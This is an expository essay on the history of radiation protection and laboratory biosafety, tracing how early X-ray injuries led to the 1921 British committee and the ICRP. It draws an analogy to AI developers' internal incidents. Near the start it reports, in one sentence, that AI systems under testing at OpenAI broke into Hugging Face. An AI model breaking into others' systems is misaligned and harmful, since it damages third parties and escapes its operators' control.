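# Safety institutions founded after practitioners' own injuries: radiation protection, biosafety and AI developers

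## What is a safety institution founded on practitioners' own injuries?

Radiation protection is the set of rules, measurements and organisations that limit the harm X-rays and radioactive materials do to people. Much of it began with doctors who injured themselves. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in November 1895, and within a year many of the people experimenting with them had burns on their hands, according to Doll (1995) in *Hazards of ionising radiation*. Some later lost fingers, then arms, and eventually died of skin cancer. In *Early X-ray workers*, Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues (2015) count 412 people who died as a result of early work with X-rays and radium, 253 of them medical doctors. In 1928 delegates to a radiology congress in Stockholm set up the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, now the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP).

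Biosafety is the equivalent practice in laboratories that handle microbes. Staff there have long caught the diseases they study. The National Research Council's *Biosafety In The Laboratory* (1989) mentions reports of typhoid, cholera, glanders, brucellosis and tetanus from around 1900. In the 1940s researchers began to count these laboratory-acquired infections systematically. In 1984 two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health, published a manual that sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4), with increasingly strict requirements for practices, equipment and building features.

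Companies that build artificial intelligence have started to have accidents of their own. In July 2026, for example, AI systems that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Could accidents like that push AI developers to bind themselves to common rules, as radiologists and microbiologists did, and would the rules last? The answer depends largely on who gets hurt, and in that respect the AI case looks rather different from the other two.

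### Who gets hurt and who writes the rules

A practitioner is someone who works directly with a hazardous technology and has a say in its use. The second condition matters because the people injured did not all have the same authority. The 392 radiation victims whose profession Kemerink and colleagues know include, besides doctors, 57 technicians, 38 engineers, a handful of nurses and nuns, and one priest. A radiologist who ran his own department could order a lead screen the morning after he noticed a burn, while the nurse working beside him could only ask for one.

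Insider harm is injury or loss to the people or organisations that develop or operate the technology. The nurse's burn counts as insider harm whether or not anybody listens to her. Third-party harm is injury or loss to people or organisations with no part in the work. For example, the National Research Council reports that six employees of a commercial laundry caught Q fever, a bacterial disease, from the linens and uniforms of a laboratory that worked with the bacterium.

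Microbiology laboratories have separate protections for staff and for people outside. Containment, which means keeping a hazard inside the place where people work on it, has two layers. Primary containment (good technique, enclosed cabinets, gloves) protects the staff and the room, and secondary containment (airlocks, ventilation, building design) protects everyone outside. Accident statistics often do not separate harm to these two groups. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, but that total combines staff infections with escapes of microbes, so it does not show how many outsiders were harmed.

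Both people and organisations can suffer insider harm. For example, a company suffers it when the company's AI system wipes the company's records. If the system breaks into somebody else's computers, that is third-party harm, even if it embarrasses the company.

Professional self-regulation means rules that members of an occupation or industry write for themselves, with or without state backing. The National Academies Press' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* applies the term to the first decades of X-ray work, when people looked to professional guidelines for protection and hardly at all to government. Radiologists still write such rules. *Occupational Protection in Interventional Radiology*, a joint guideline by a European and an American society of radiologists who treat patients under live X-ray imaging, covers the safety of the people doing the procedures.

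### Norms, codes, bodies and laws

"Self-regulation" covers several things of very different strength, and the historical cases reached them at different times.

A norm is an unwritten habit that practitioners expect of one another. Doll recounts that by 1905 one German X-ray expert was working in what a contemporary described as a suit of armour. A personal precaution like this becomes a norm once colleagues think less of anyone who works without it.

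A published code states in writing what practitioners are expected to do. The German Roentgen Society issued one in 1913, and its British counterpart did so in 1915. People can ignore a code, and Doll judges that few paid much attention to the British one. CDC's biosafety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is also a code, since it presents its contents as guidelines and best practices.

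A standing body is a group of people with a continuing duty to maintain the rules and revise them when the evidence changes. The committee of 1928 was one. Its successor, the ICRP, issued recommendations in 1977, 1990 and 2007, and many countries review their legislation when a new set appears, according to *Principles of Radiological Protection* from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The ICRP can only recommend, whereas a self-regulatory organisation, which industry pays for, sets rules for its members and enforces them, often under government supervision.

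Law is the stage at which the state can punish violations. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 brought radioactive materials in medicine under a federal commission with power to license and inspect, 41 years after the German code. Code, body and law do not necessarily arrive in that order. The ICRP's own chronology lists radiation regulations in several countries during the 1920s, some of them presumably older than the committee. The categories also overlap. The US counterpart of the ICRP received a charter from Congress in 1964 but remained outside government. From 1959 a federal council had instructions to draw on the counterpart's expertise, while government agencies continued to set binding limits.

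Unlike radiologists in 1913, AI developers already face laws that cover their internal work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes three legal frameworks, from California, New York and the European Union, that require developers to plan for and report on the risks of using their own models internally. Any rules AI developers write for themselves will have to fit around existing laws, and some may be written to satisfy them.

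### What radiation does to tissue

X-rays and the radiation from radium are ionising, which means they carry enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. This can break molecules that a cell depends on, including DNA. The damaged cell may die or survive with an altered gene, and the injuries that result from these two outcomes follow quite different patterns.

Radiation burns come from dead cells. A tissue can lose some of its cells without any visible result, and ICRPaedia's *Effects of Exposure* explains that an injury appears only when radiation has killed or disabled a critical number of them. The injury therefore appears only above a threshold dose, and it gets worse as the dose rises further. The ICRP calls these threshold effects "deterministic effects" or "tissue reactions". Anaemia can arise in the same way, when the bone marrow loses too many of the cells that make blood.

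The doses involved are large. According to ICRPaedia, no threshold effects are expected below 100 milligray. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue. Kemerink and colleagues put reddening of the skin at about 2 gray in a single exposure and an open ulcer at about 24. Lasting skin damage appears in half of those who receive 17 gray at once, or 69 gray spread over a long period. The early workers who died of skin cancer must generally have received doses of about that size, and often more.

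Cancer starts from a cell that survives with a mutation, and whether it starts is a matter of chance. A larger radiation dose makes the cancer more likely but not more severe, which is how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Stochastic effects* defines a stochastic, or chance, effect. According to ICRPaedia, 200 millisieverts on top of natural background raises a person's risk of fatal cancer from about 25% to about 26%. (The sievert adjusts the absorbed dose for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches.) The evidence is reliable above 100 millisieverts but unclear below. For practical purposes, the ICRP assumes that the added risk is proportional to the dose even at low doses, with no safe threshold, so 20 millisieverts would add about 0.1 percentage points. It calls this assumption prudent but doubts that anyone will be able to verify it.

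The difference affects who can notice the harm. A radiologist who sees a burn on his own hand has a fair idea where he got it, but nobody can see a one-point rise in cancer risk in a single patient or colleague. Detecting that rise takes records on large groups of people and years of waiting. Skin cancer in the pioneers was a partial exception, because their doses were so high that tumours grew in skin that was already visibly damaged. This misled experts, who, Doll writes, generally believed from 1928 until 1945 that avoiding visible tissue damage would also avoid cancer. A rule with that aim could prevent every burn while some workers still died of leukaemia.

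### How microbes reach laboratory workers

*A Review of Accidental Aerosol Generation in Laboratories and Laboratory-associated Infections* (Ravnholdt, Ratnesar-Shumate and Santarpia, 2025) describes the main routes of infection. A needle can slip and inject the worker. Contaminated material can reach the eyes, nose or lips through a splash or an unwashed hand. Workers can inhale microbes. They can also swallow them, classically through mouth pipetting, which means sucking liquid up a glass tube. The rules for even the lowest biosafety level prohibit mouth pipetting.

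Inhalation causes the most trouble because ordinary bench work throws fine droplets into the air without anyone noticing. The review reports experiments in which novices diluting and plating samples put an average of 14.7 live microbes into each cubic metre of air, compared with 9.9 for experienced colleagues. In other tests, flicking open a small snap-top tube produced 8,000. People nearby can breathe in the droplets too. One technician caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, without ever handling the bacterium, because other people worked with it in the same laboratory.

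A laboratory worker who catches an infection often knows what made her ill but not when she caught it. Ravnholdt and colleagues found 125 infections in published reports that pointed to inhalation, and for 101 of them the only source identified was unspecific laboratory procedures. In the surveys that the National Research Council summarises, fewer than 20% of infections were linked to a known accident. Still, a brucellosis researcher who develops brucellosis can suspect her workplace without statistical evidence. This makes the cause much easier to recognise than in radiation-induced cancer, where nothing about the disease indicates its origin. The difference is smaller for infections such as tuberculosis, which a worker could as easily have caught outside the laboratory.

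### AI agents, and why developers meet them first

The AI models discussed here are programs that have learned, from enormous quantities of text and other data, to produce text and computer code on request. An AI agent is such a model with tools attached. Someone gives it a goal, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. The model produces a first step, for example a command to run. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next step. This loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

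A person who reads a chatbot's bad answer can decide whether to act on it, but an agent may have already deleted a file or logged in to a server by the time anyone notices its error. The damage an agent can do depends on its abilities and on the passwords, permissions and network connections it can use, including any that its operators left open by mistake.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are the first to encounter each new model because it runs on their machines. They train it on practice tasks, test it for dangerous abilities and let their own engineers work with it. Maheshwari and colleagues say this period lasts weeks or months before any public release. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced skills relevant to cyberattacks, which the company used internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. An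 internal incident is an unintended harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system during its developer's own training, testing or use.

Developers are in roughly the same position as the first X-ray experimenters, closest to a new technology whose effects nobody has yet worked out. But the comparison has a serious weakness. An X-ray tube injures people near it, while an AI agent with a network connection can do its first damage to a stranger far away and leave its developers unharmed. "Internal" describes where the system was running, so an internal incident can harm only third parties.

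### "Founded after" is not "founded because of"

The ICRP was founded after radiologists suffered burns, and biosafety levels were introduced after microbiologists became infected. Neither sequence proves that injury was the cause, because professions set up committees for many reasons.

The most direct evidence of why an institution was founded would be reasons that its founders wrote down at the time. The German code of 1913 has something close to this. According to the National Academies Press history, the society cited the deaths of radiologists when it issued its guidelines. The ICRP says its founders in 1928 were responding to growing concern about effects in the medical community. That is probably right, but an organisation's later account of its origins is weaker evidence than a document from the founding meeting would be.

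Other possible causes also have to be considered. Doll links the British code of 1915 to the First World War, when hospitals had to take on large numbers of new operators to X-ray the wounded. On his account, the arrival of so many beginners prompted the code, and people knew what to warn them about because experienced operators had been injured. The biosafety levels also have more than one source. The National Research Council notes that they parallel four levels in separate guidelines for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms.

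The content of the rules is also evidence, because rules driven by injuries should fit those injuries, as a ban on mouth pipetting fits infections caught by mouth. Comparing cases helps most. If a profession had many injured members but no safety institution, or founded one only long after the injuries, then injury is not enough by itself to produce one, though it might still be necessary.

Whether the rules then reduced the harm is a separate question. Kemerink and colleagues estimate that someone who took up X-ray work in 1896 had a better than 10% chance of eventually dying from it. For those who started between 1900 and 1908 the figure was 1–2%, and by 1935 it was close to zero. They admit that the 1896 estimate is shaky, but there is little doubt that most of the fall came before the first code of 1913, and so well before the committee of 1928. They attribute the fall to better equipment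 and more careful behaviour. Comparing only 1896 with 1935 would therefore credit the committee with improvements that individual radiologists and manufacturers had already made.

This does not rule out injury as the founders' motive, because the deaths came long after the exposures. Practitioners who died of X-ray skin cancer died on average 30 years after they began the work. At that average, a man who began in 1898 would have died in 1928, the year the committee was founded, from practices most of his colleagues had long since given up.

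## Why did 25 years pass between the first X-ray burns and the first protection committee?

Experimenters burned their hands within months of Röntgen's discovery, and useful advice on avoiding burns appeared in print before the end of 1896. By 1901, experiments had provided good evidence that the rays themselves did the damage. Ignorance therefore explains perhaps the first five years of the delay. For the other twenty, radiologists knew roughly how to protect themselves but left precautions up to each operator.

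### Burns with no agreed cause

In March 1896 Thomas Edison reported that his eyes were sore and red after long experiments with X-rays. In July G. M. Frey of Boston gave a fuller account, which Uwe Busch and Arpan Banerjee quote in their history of radiation protection in International Day of Radiology's *IDoR 2013 Story of Radiology Volume2* (2013). Frey had exposed his hand for ten or fifteen minutes a day for about a week. The skin turned brown, then the hand swelled, went blue and blistered. When he stopped, it began to heal. Then he thoughtlessly used the same hand for a minute or so to test three tubes, and the healing stopped for days.

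Operators routinely tested X-ray tubes on their own hands. The penetrating power of the rays, which operators called hardness, varied with the quality of the vacuum in the tube. The quickest way to check it was to hold a hand between the tube and a fluorescent screen and see how clearly the bones showed. An operator who did this before every patient repeatedly exposed the same few square inches of skin.

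Late in 1896 the American physicist Elihu Thomson held the little finger of his left hand near an X-ray tube for half an hour a day over several days. The finger became painful, stiff and blistered, which convinced him that X-rays could cause injury. Many prominent physicians still denied it. Some blamed unusually sensitive skin, according to Lambert's *Radiation*, a history of early warnings about the hazard. More blamed static electricity, which was plausible because the tubes ran at very high voltages. If they were right, the rays themselves were harmless and a grounded sheet of aluminium would protect the patient.

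Commercial interest may have encouraged this theory. Thomson and Frey had developed competing types of generator, and in December 1896, five months after describing his blisters, Frey published "X-rays harmless with the static machine". In 1897, the editor of the *American X-Ray Journal* wrote that he could find no rational basis for believing that X-rays had ever injured human tissue.

In 1898 the Röntgen Society in London asked operators to report their injuries, hoping to learn what caused the burns, and German radiologists copied the survey. Neither survey produced a clear answer, but experiments gave better evidence. In Vienna in October 1900, Robert Kienböck presented evidence that the rays caused the burns. A few months later, the Boston dentist William Rollins reported that X-rays had killed guinea pigs inside a grounded metal cage, which would have shielded them from static charge.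 Within two weeks, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman replied that the daily use of X-rays in large hospitals without harm deserved more emphasis than the death of two guinea pigs.

### Time, distance and shielding

Wolfram Fuchs, a German-born engineer who ran an X-ray laboratory in Chicago, had performed more than 1,400 examinations by the end of 1896. That December he advised readers of the *Western Electrician* to keep the exposure as short as possible, keep the tube at least 12 inches from the body, and rub Vaseline into the skin. Vaseline stops practically no X-rays, but the first two measures are still standard. Distance is especially effective because the intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a person who steps back from one foot to three receives about a ninth of the dose.

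Rollins, who had injured his own hand with X-rays, supplied the shielding. He wanted the tube inside a box that let out only a narrow cone of rays, a cover over every part of the patient that the doctor did not need to see, and protective glasses for the doctor. By his test, which Lambert describes, the box was shielded well enough if a photographic plate outside it did not fog in seven minutes.

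Most of the guidance needed for a safety code had been published by 1903. That year Heinrich Albers-Schönberg, a Hamburg radiologist, published protection rules for his colleagues and warned them against testing tubes on their hands. Lead-impregnated rubber also became available. In Britain, gloves, aprons and enclosed tubes were in routine use after 1905, though not everywhere. The International Day of Radiology history describes an X-ray engineer who performed about 400 examinations a month without protection, and it traces his injuries from 1904 to 1924.

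Fuchs and Albers-Schönberg had both taken large doses before they published their advice, and later precautions could not undo that exposure. Surgeons amputated Fuchs's fingers and thumbs one after another. He retired in 1905, tried to write a book about X-ray work but could not finish it because of the pain in his hands, and died of cancer in 1907. Albers-Schönberg died of his radiation injuries in 1921.

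### Cancers, amputations and a committee that never met

Clarence Dally had worked with X-rays as Edison's assistant since 1896. He developed severe dermatitis and cancer, lost an arm to amputation and died in 1904. News of his cancer came out at about the same time as a report by a doctor named Frieben, who told Hamburg's medical society in October 1902 about a patient whose skin cancer had grown on an X-ray injury. Historians usually count Frieben's patient as the first reported case of cancer caused by X-rays.

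In 1903 Edison told a newspaper that Dally's injury was serious, but that people now understood the effects of long exposure and could work safely behind a quarter of an inch of lead. He said he would have continued himself if his wife had let him. That much lead would have stopped nearly all the radiation from a tube of the time, but each operator had to buy it and stand behind it. By 1911 a German survey had collected 54 cases of X-ray cancer.

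The injury of John Hall-Edwards, a radiologist in Birmingham, came closer than any other British case to producing an institution. He wrote that his dermatitis had begun nine years earlier, and that after about six years the fingers of his left hand started to weaken. Eventually they were useless, he carried the arm in a sling, and a cancerous ulcer on the back of the hand hurt so much that he agreed to amputation.

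In November 1908 Hall-Edwards lectured on X-ray dermatitis and its prevention to the electrotherapeutic section of the Royal Society of Medicine, where many British medical radiologists met. The section resolved that a committee should consider protective measures and draw up rules, and it planned to put the proposal to the society's council. The section's later proceedings contain no evidence that the committee was ever formed.

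This episode is hard to explain if injuries simply lead to institutions. In 1908, British radiologists had a well-known colleague with an amputated hand, a list of precautions that worked and a formal proposal for a committee, but the next proposal came more than twelve years later.

### Rules on the wall, and a wartime resolution

German radiologists acted sooner. Their society circulated a draft instruction sheet in 1912, could not yet agree on it, and finished it in 1913. It decided to print 10,000 copies that could be hung on a wall and to give them free to manufacturers, which was a sensible way to reach people who owned an X-ray machine but did not attend congresses. The society was concerned about insurance as well as the deaths of colleagues. In the same year, a Stuttgart insurer agreed to cover X-ray injuries by treating them as accidents rather than as occupational diseases, which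 it did not cover.

Posting a sheet on a wall did not provide for inspections, and the war began the following year. The German society did not return to the subject until the 1920s, when it surveyed injuries again and adopted new guidelines in April 1924.

In June 1915, Britain's Röntgen Society discussed protective devices. Sidney Russ, a physicist at the Middlesex Hospital in London, was worried about the novices the army was recruiting for X-ray work. The society resolved that all operators should adopt strict rules. One rule forbade them to test a tube on the hand or any other part of the body, a practice Albers-Schönberg had warned against twelve years earlier.

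The society had no means of enforcing the resolution, and the military command wanted thousands of pictures of fractures and bullets. Much of the apparatus was primitive, and many operators had no training. Robert Knox, a radiologist at King's College Hospital who advised the War Office on X-rays, wanted a much stronger measure than a resolution: regular inspections of every hospital department by acknowledged experts.

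### Why good advice was not enough

X-ray injuries appeared slowly, which made caution difficult. In 1916 J. H. Gardiner, then president of the Röntgen Society, pointed out that X-rays do not hurt at the time, so operators carried on for weeks before they saw the result. Eller (1920), in *Dangers Incurred by the X-Ray Operator*, gives an example from dentistry. He bought the best machine he could afford, and the sellers assured him repeatedly that he did not need a lead screen. About a year later a rash that looked like poison ivy broke out on the fingers of his right hand. A doctor told him to paint it with iodine, and it went away after some weeks, so a busy man would have had no reason to change how he worked.

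No one could say how much exposure was too much, because there was no agreed unit. Operators estimated doses from the colour change of chemical pastilles or the darkening of photographic paper. In 1913 two researchers in Lyon complained that the unit they measured was very different from the one their Paris colleagues measured under the same name. Some people improvised ways to check their own exposure. Rome Vernon Wagner, who made X-ray tubes in Chicago, told a meeting in 1907 that he carried a photographic plate in his pocket and developed it every evening to see whether the rays had reached him. He already had cancer and died six months later. In 1918 Russ organised similar checks for hospital staff, using small plates, calibrated by his team, in lead holders.

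The lack of a standard unit of radiation dose explains why nobody set a dose limit before the 1920s, but it is a poor explanation for the delay in forming a committee. The röntgen was not adopted until 1928, and the British committee of 1921 wrote its rules without it.

Many radiologists also believed that careful people did not get hurt. In 1910 a president of the Röntgen Society said that burns were by then due to the operator's ignorance or carelessness, and he suggested a statement to reassure the public. This belief was convenient for the profession because it blamed each new injury on the victim and left nothing to organise. It also assumed that protective equipment worked. *Ineffectual Protection in Radiology* (1913) reports that Th. Nogier, one of the two Lyon researchers, demonstrated equipment that did not: a leaded rubber cap that let X-rays through, a "lead glass" plate from a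 leading manufacturer that was ordinary glass, and spectacles in which only one lens stopped the rays. In 1920 Fischer was still telling dentists, in *How to Secure X-Ray Protection*, not to rely on any single device and to stand well back behind a lead screen.

When radiologists did act together, they often focused on who should be allowed to use X-rays rather than on protection. A congress in Berlin declared in 1905 that X-ray examination and treatment were purely medical work, and in 1906 the French Academy of Medicine held that laypeople who used X-rays medically were practising illegally. The main argument was harm to patients. One French doctor objected that courts had made plenty of qualified physicians pay damages for burns, so a medical diploma was evidently no protection, but he lost the vote. Excluding competitors looked like a safety measure and cost doctors less than shielding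 their own departments.

### Martyrs

The profession honoured its injured members. When Mihran Kassabian of Philadelphia died of X-ray burns in 1910, aged 42, the obituary *Dr. Mihran K. Kassabian* (1910) called his life "a sacrifice on the altar of science". *Radiation Evangelists* (2022), a history of the early enthusiasts, presents them as people who promoted the rays, fought the sceptics and became martyrs. Its leading example is Heber Robarts, who founded the *American X-Ray Journal*, whose editor had seen no evidence of injury in 1897.

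The best-known expression of this attitude is a monument in Hamburg. The German Röntgen Society put it up in April 1936 beside the radiology department of St George's Hospital, where Albers-Schönberg had worked. It carried 169 names from 15 countries, including 40 French, 39 American, 20 German and 14 British. The society later added 28 British names, and Kemerink and colleagues found eight Dutch victims missing even from the book that accompanies the memorial.

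Pride in sacrifice probably played some part in the delay, because admiring martyrs' deaths could take the place of preventing them. In his 1916 address, Gardiner said that the most active and earnest workers were the worst victims, mentioned the "empty chairs at our councils", and then dropped what he called an unhappy subject. But people also used martyrdom as an argument for protection. The letter to *The Times* that announced the British committee in 1921 appeared under the heading "Science and its martyrs: Pioneers' need of protection".

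### The spring of 1921

William Ironside Bruce was in charge of X-ray work at Charing Cross Hospital in London and also worked at the children's hospital in Great Ormond Street. In 1907 he published an atlas of normal X-ray pictures that showed readers exactly how to position the tube and the patient, an early attempt to standardise technique. According to *Fellow-Workers and the Roll of Honour* (1915), a notice in the magazine *The Hospital*, Bruce, Stanley Melville and George Harrison Orton were the three specialists chosen to run the X-ray department of the new King George military hospital.

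Bruce died in March 1921, in his forties, of aplastic anaemia, a disease in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. His obituarist called for firm steps to stop "this appalling loss of life", as AuntMinnieEurope's *Ironside Bruce and the sacrifices made by the early x-ray martyrs* (2021) records. The newspapers took up the story and asked whether hospitals shielded their X-ray tubes properly. The Röntgen Society's journal replied that the press was better at lurid writing than at science. A medical journal later described Bruce's illness without naming him, although the newspapers already had.

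A committee was announced within about a week of the news reports. In his letter to *The Times*, *Science and its martyrs*, Knox (1921) cited Bruce's death, said that members of the radiological societies would investigate methods of protection, and asked for donations to a research fund.

The committee held its preliminary meeting on 18 May at the Royal Society of Medicine. The notice *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921) lists the bodies that nominated members, including the Röntgen Society, the Institute of Physics, the National Physical Laboratory (the country's centre for measurement standards) and the same electrotherapeutic section whose 1908 proposal had led to nothing. Of the ten members, seven were apparently doctors, two were physicists and one manufactured X-ray tubes, so the nurses and technicians who worked beside the tubes had no seat. Sir Humphry Rolleston, an eminent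 physician, took the chair and largely paid for the first memorandum. Russ served as secretary, and Melville and Orton each shared the post with him for a time. According to Thomas, in *The advent of radiation protection through WWI radiology martyrs*, Melville and Orton both had radiation injuries.

The committee had its first memorandum ready by July, after about two months, and could write it that quickly because most of the knowledge was old. The memorandum limited X-ray staff to seven working hours a day and gave them Sundays and some further time off each week, to be spent outdoors if possible, and a month's holiday a year. It had a long section on radium. Besides the rays, the committee recognised two other dangers of X-ray work: electric shock from exposed cables and the toxic gases that high-voltage discharges produce. It also stated that efficient protection and suitable working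 conditions could avoid the danger of over-exposure, which was reassuring to the public as well as useful to staff.

### Did Bruce's death cause the committee?

Thomas says the outcry over Bruce's death produced the committee. His article cites no document from 1921 for this, but Knox's letter from that year both names Bruce and announces the committee. British Institute of Radiology's *1930s radiology* describes Melville, who had worked alongside Bruce during the war, as a major force in forming the committee after Bruce's death. The committee's minute books also survive, according to Wellcome Collection's archive catalogue *British Institute of Radiology*, and may show the founders' own reasons.

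But many British radiologists had died before Bruce and no committee followed, so something else must have changed, possibly the equipment. In 1913 the American engineer William Coolidge introduced a tube with a far greater output. Lambert credits it with lowering doses, because some exposures with the early tubes had lasted more than an hour. The International Day of Radiology history lists it among the reasons radiologists needed more protection. Both may be right, since the dose for one picture could fall while the number of pictures and the power of the rays increased. AuntMinnieEurope links the more powerful equipment to a change in how radiologists died, with aplastic anaemia becoming more common.

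Soft rays stop in the skin, while hard rays reach the bone marrow. In 1896 Thomson recommended hard rays because he reasoned that rays the skin did not absorb could not injure it. He was right about the skin, but operators who followed his advice probably had fewer burns and so lost the only warning sign they knew.

Doctors had begun to suspect well before 1921 that radiation harmed the blood. Max Levy-Dorn noticed blood changes in Berlin in 1905, and Russ warned British colleagues about them during the war. In 1920 J. C. Mottram reported abnormal blood in people who handled radium for medical treatment in London. He also attributed three deaths to anaemia, although other illnesses were later found to be the immediate cause of two of them. Russ, who became one of the committee's secretaries, had worked with Mottram on the effects of small doses, so at least one secretary had scientific reasons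 for wanting the committee before Bruce died. The long section on radium also fits Mottram's findings better than it fits the death of an X-ray specialist. The warning about exposed cables fits neither, but a French radiologist had recently been electrocuted at work.

The profession's reputation was also at risk. In 1921, on the way home from Bruce's memorial service, Melville heard that a powerful newspaper intended to warn the public against X-rays, and he confirmed this at its office. He told a meeting ten years later how close radiology had come to a press campaign. Although he was recalling events from long before, his account is easier to believe because it does not flatter the profession. Newspapers had written about X-ray burns as early as 1904, and radiologists had replied that X-rays were harmless in skilled hands. It was difficult to say that after the death of Bruce, who had written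 a standard book on technique.

Comparison with other countries helps show how much one British death can explain. The French Academy of Medicine received a report on the dangers of radium and X-rays on 7 June 1921, a few weeks after the British committee first met. The report began by calling the public's recent fears unjustified, and its author did not want the state to classify radiology as an unhealthy industry. When a doctor from Lyon described a fatal X-ray anaemia to French radiologists that November, one of them objected that generalising from the case would discourage young people from entering the specialty. American radiologists may have acted before the British and the French. The International Day of Radiology history dates their protection committee to 1920, although they did not publish recommendations until September 1922. National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996)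 credits the Philadelphia radiologist George Pfahler with encouraging the American societies to act.

Three countries were acting at almost the same time, so Britain would probably have had a committee within a few years even if Bruce had lived. His death best explains why it came in the spring of 1921 and why two of his injured colleagues helped to run it. But radiologists' injuries had been obvious since the 1890s. The new development in 1921 was that newspapers were about to tell patients to fear X-rays, and the committee's founders knew it.

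## How did radiation protection become an international body with dose limits?

The British committee of 1921 could write rules but had nobody to check whether hospitals followed them, so the National Physical Laboratory started a national inspection programme the same year. This was roughly what Knox had wanted during the war, except that no law required hospitals to let the inspectors in. According to the National Academies Press history, the US National Bureau of Standards followed the British model in 1927 with a voluntary programme. Its staff calibrated equipment and visited laboratories to judge the safety of their X-ray machines.

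Physicists became involved in what had been mainly a doctors' problem when a measurement laboratory began carrying out inspections. ICRP's *Key Figures* describes one of them, George Kaye of the National Physical Laboratory, as a driving force behind the international committee. In the early 1920s, inspectors could measure the thickness of a lead screen and the voltage of a tube, but they had no agreed way to state how much radiation reached the person behind the screen.

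### Why the unit came before the limit

Radiologists held their first international congress in London in 1925 and set up a committee on units, which is now the International Commission on Radiation Units and Measurements (ICRU). They did not set up an international protection committee until their second congress, in Stockholm in 1928.

A dose limit is harder to check than a rule requiring two millimetres of lead, because it needs a quantity that hospitals in different countries will measure in the same way. In 1925 the usual measure was the erythema dose, the exposure that just reddens the skin, but doctors did not agree on what counted as red. One definition was the dose that produced a faint reddening or bronzing in 80% of patients within ten to twenty days. Another was the dose that made scalp hair fall out in three weeks, or clearly reddened the skin of a young blonde. The result also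 depended on the patient's age and complexion, the type of rays, and how well the doctor could see colours.

The erythema dose had a worse defect for protecting staff. A sensible limit lies far below the exposure that reddens skin, and a hundredth of an erythema dose causes no reddening. Experts could argue about such a limit on paper, but an inspector could not check whether a hospital kept to it by looking for reddened skin.

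Physicists proposed measuring the effect of X-rays on air instead. X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, and an instrument called an ionisation chamber collects the freed charge. The French physicist Paul Villard had suggested a unit of this kind in 1908. By the mid-1920s there were two rival versions, both abbreviated R. The German one came from measurements in air, while the French one compared X-rays with the radiation from a gram of radium. A French R was about half the size of a German one.

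In 1928 the Stockholm congress settled on the röntgen (r) as the unit for X-rays. One röntgen is the quantity of X-rays that frees one electrostatic unit of charge, or about two billion electrons, in a cubic centimetre of air at 0°C and normal pressure. Because the unit measures the effect on air, the dose to a person has to be converted from it, and one röntgen of X-rays deposits a little under 10 milligray in soft tissue. The advantage of the röntgen was that any well-equipped laboratory could reproduce it without burning anyone.

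### Stockholm, July 1928

The same congress adopted 41 recommendations on protection, none of which contained a dose limit. The Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray and Radium Protection* (1929) gives the full text in English and attributes its general form to the British committee, whose rules people had found quite satisfactory over several years of use. The British had therefore tested the approach for seven years before other countries took it up, although "satisfactory" presumably meant that departments could work under the rules and saw no injuries. Nobody had yet followed the staff for long enough to count cancers.

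The congress's rules made the head of each department responsible for providing safe conditions for staff. The congress kept the British committee's seven-hour day and month's holiday, and limited the working week to five days. It said X-ray rooms should be above ground, with windows, light-coloured walls, a temperature of about 18°C and ventilation that changed the air ten times an hour. These measures fit a belief that fresh air and rest helped the body withstand radiation. They did not block X-rays, though the ventilation did remove toxic gases given off by high-voltage equipment.

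The rules on shielding were more precise, calling for at least 1 millimetre of lead around the tube for machines of up to 75 kilovolts, increasing in steps to 5 millimetres at 225 kilovolts. The congress preferred that operators treating patients stay outside the room. It also gave a test for whether the operator's usual position was safe. In the dark, a person with rested eyes should not be able to see a fluorescent screen glow there. This test was a kind of dose limit, similar to the one Rollins had done with a photographic plate in Boston a generation earlier.

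Radium needed different precautions because it cannot be switched off. Workers were to handle it with long forceps, preferably wooden, and keep it in a safe behind 5 centimetres of lead for every 100 milligrams. Nurses were not to stay in the room with patients undergoing radium treatment. Unskilled work with radium, including nursing, was preferably to be done by temporary staff, who should do it for no more than six months.

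That last recommendation makes sense if radiation harms only people whose dose exceeds a threshold, because replacing a nurse twice a year keeps each nurse below it. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, as the ICRP now assumes, the recommendation prevents no cancers, because it spreads the same total dose over more women, each at a smaller risk. The delegates listed the effects to guard against as injuries to superficial tissues, disturbances of internal organs and changes in the blood, but did not name cancer.

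### Who was on the committee

The congress elected a committee to continue the work, with one representative each from England, France, America, Germany, Sweden and Italy. The ICRP counts seven founding members, presumably because Britain supplied both honorary secretaries, Kaye and Stanley Melville. Rolf Sievert, a 32-year-old Swedish physicist, took the chair for the congress. The American member, Lauriston Taylor of the Bureau of Standards, was 26.

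Only two of the committee's seven members were medical doctors. One of them, Melville, had radiation damage himself and had helped to start the British committee after Ironside Bruce died. But Kaye and Taylor were physicists at government measurement laboratories, and physicists had not been the main victims, so the committee was not a group of injured radiologists making rules for one another.

The profession still regulated itself in the sense that radiologists called the congress, elected the committee and had to follow its advice in their own departments. Physicists in government posts supplied knowledge that most radiologists lacked. The state largely paid for this help by providing laboratories and salaries, but the physicists' posts gave them no authority over hospitals. The term "self-regulation" fits nurses and technicians less well, because the rules covered their working lives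 and they had no representative on the committee.

### The first limit

Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist at an X-ray equipment manufacturer in New York, proposed a tolerance dose to American radiologists in 1924 and published it the following year. A tolerance dose was the exposure a healthy worker could supposedly bear without injury. He visited several well-shielded X-ray departments and estimated that the operators received about a tenth of an erythema dose a month, based on the tube's current and voltage, the shielding, their distance from the tube and the length of the exposures. None of the operators showed signs of injury, so he took that level to be tolerable, divided it by ten for safety, and recommended a maximum of one hundredth of an erythema dose in 30 days.

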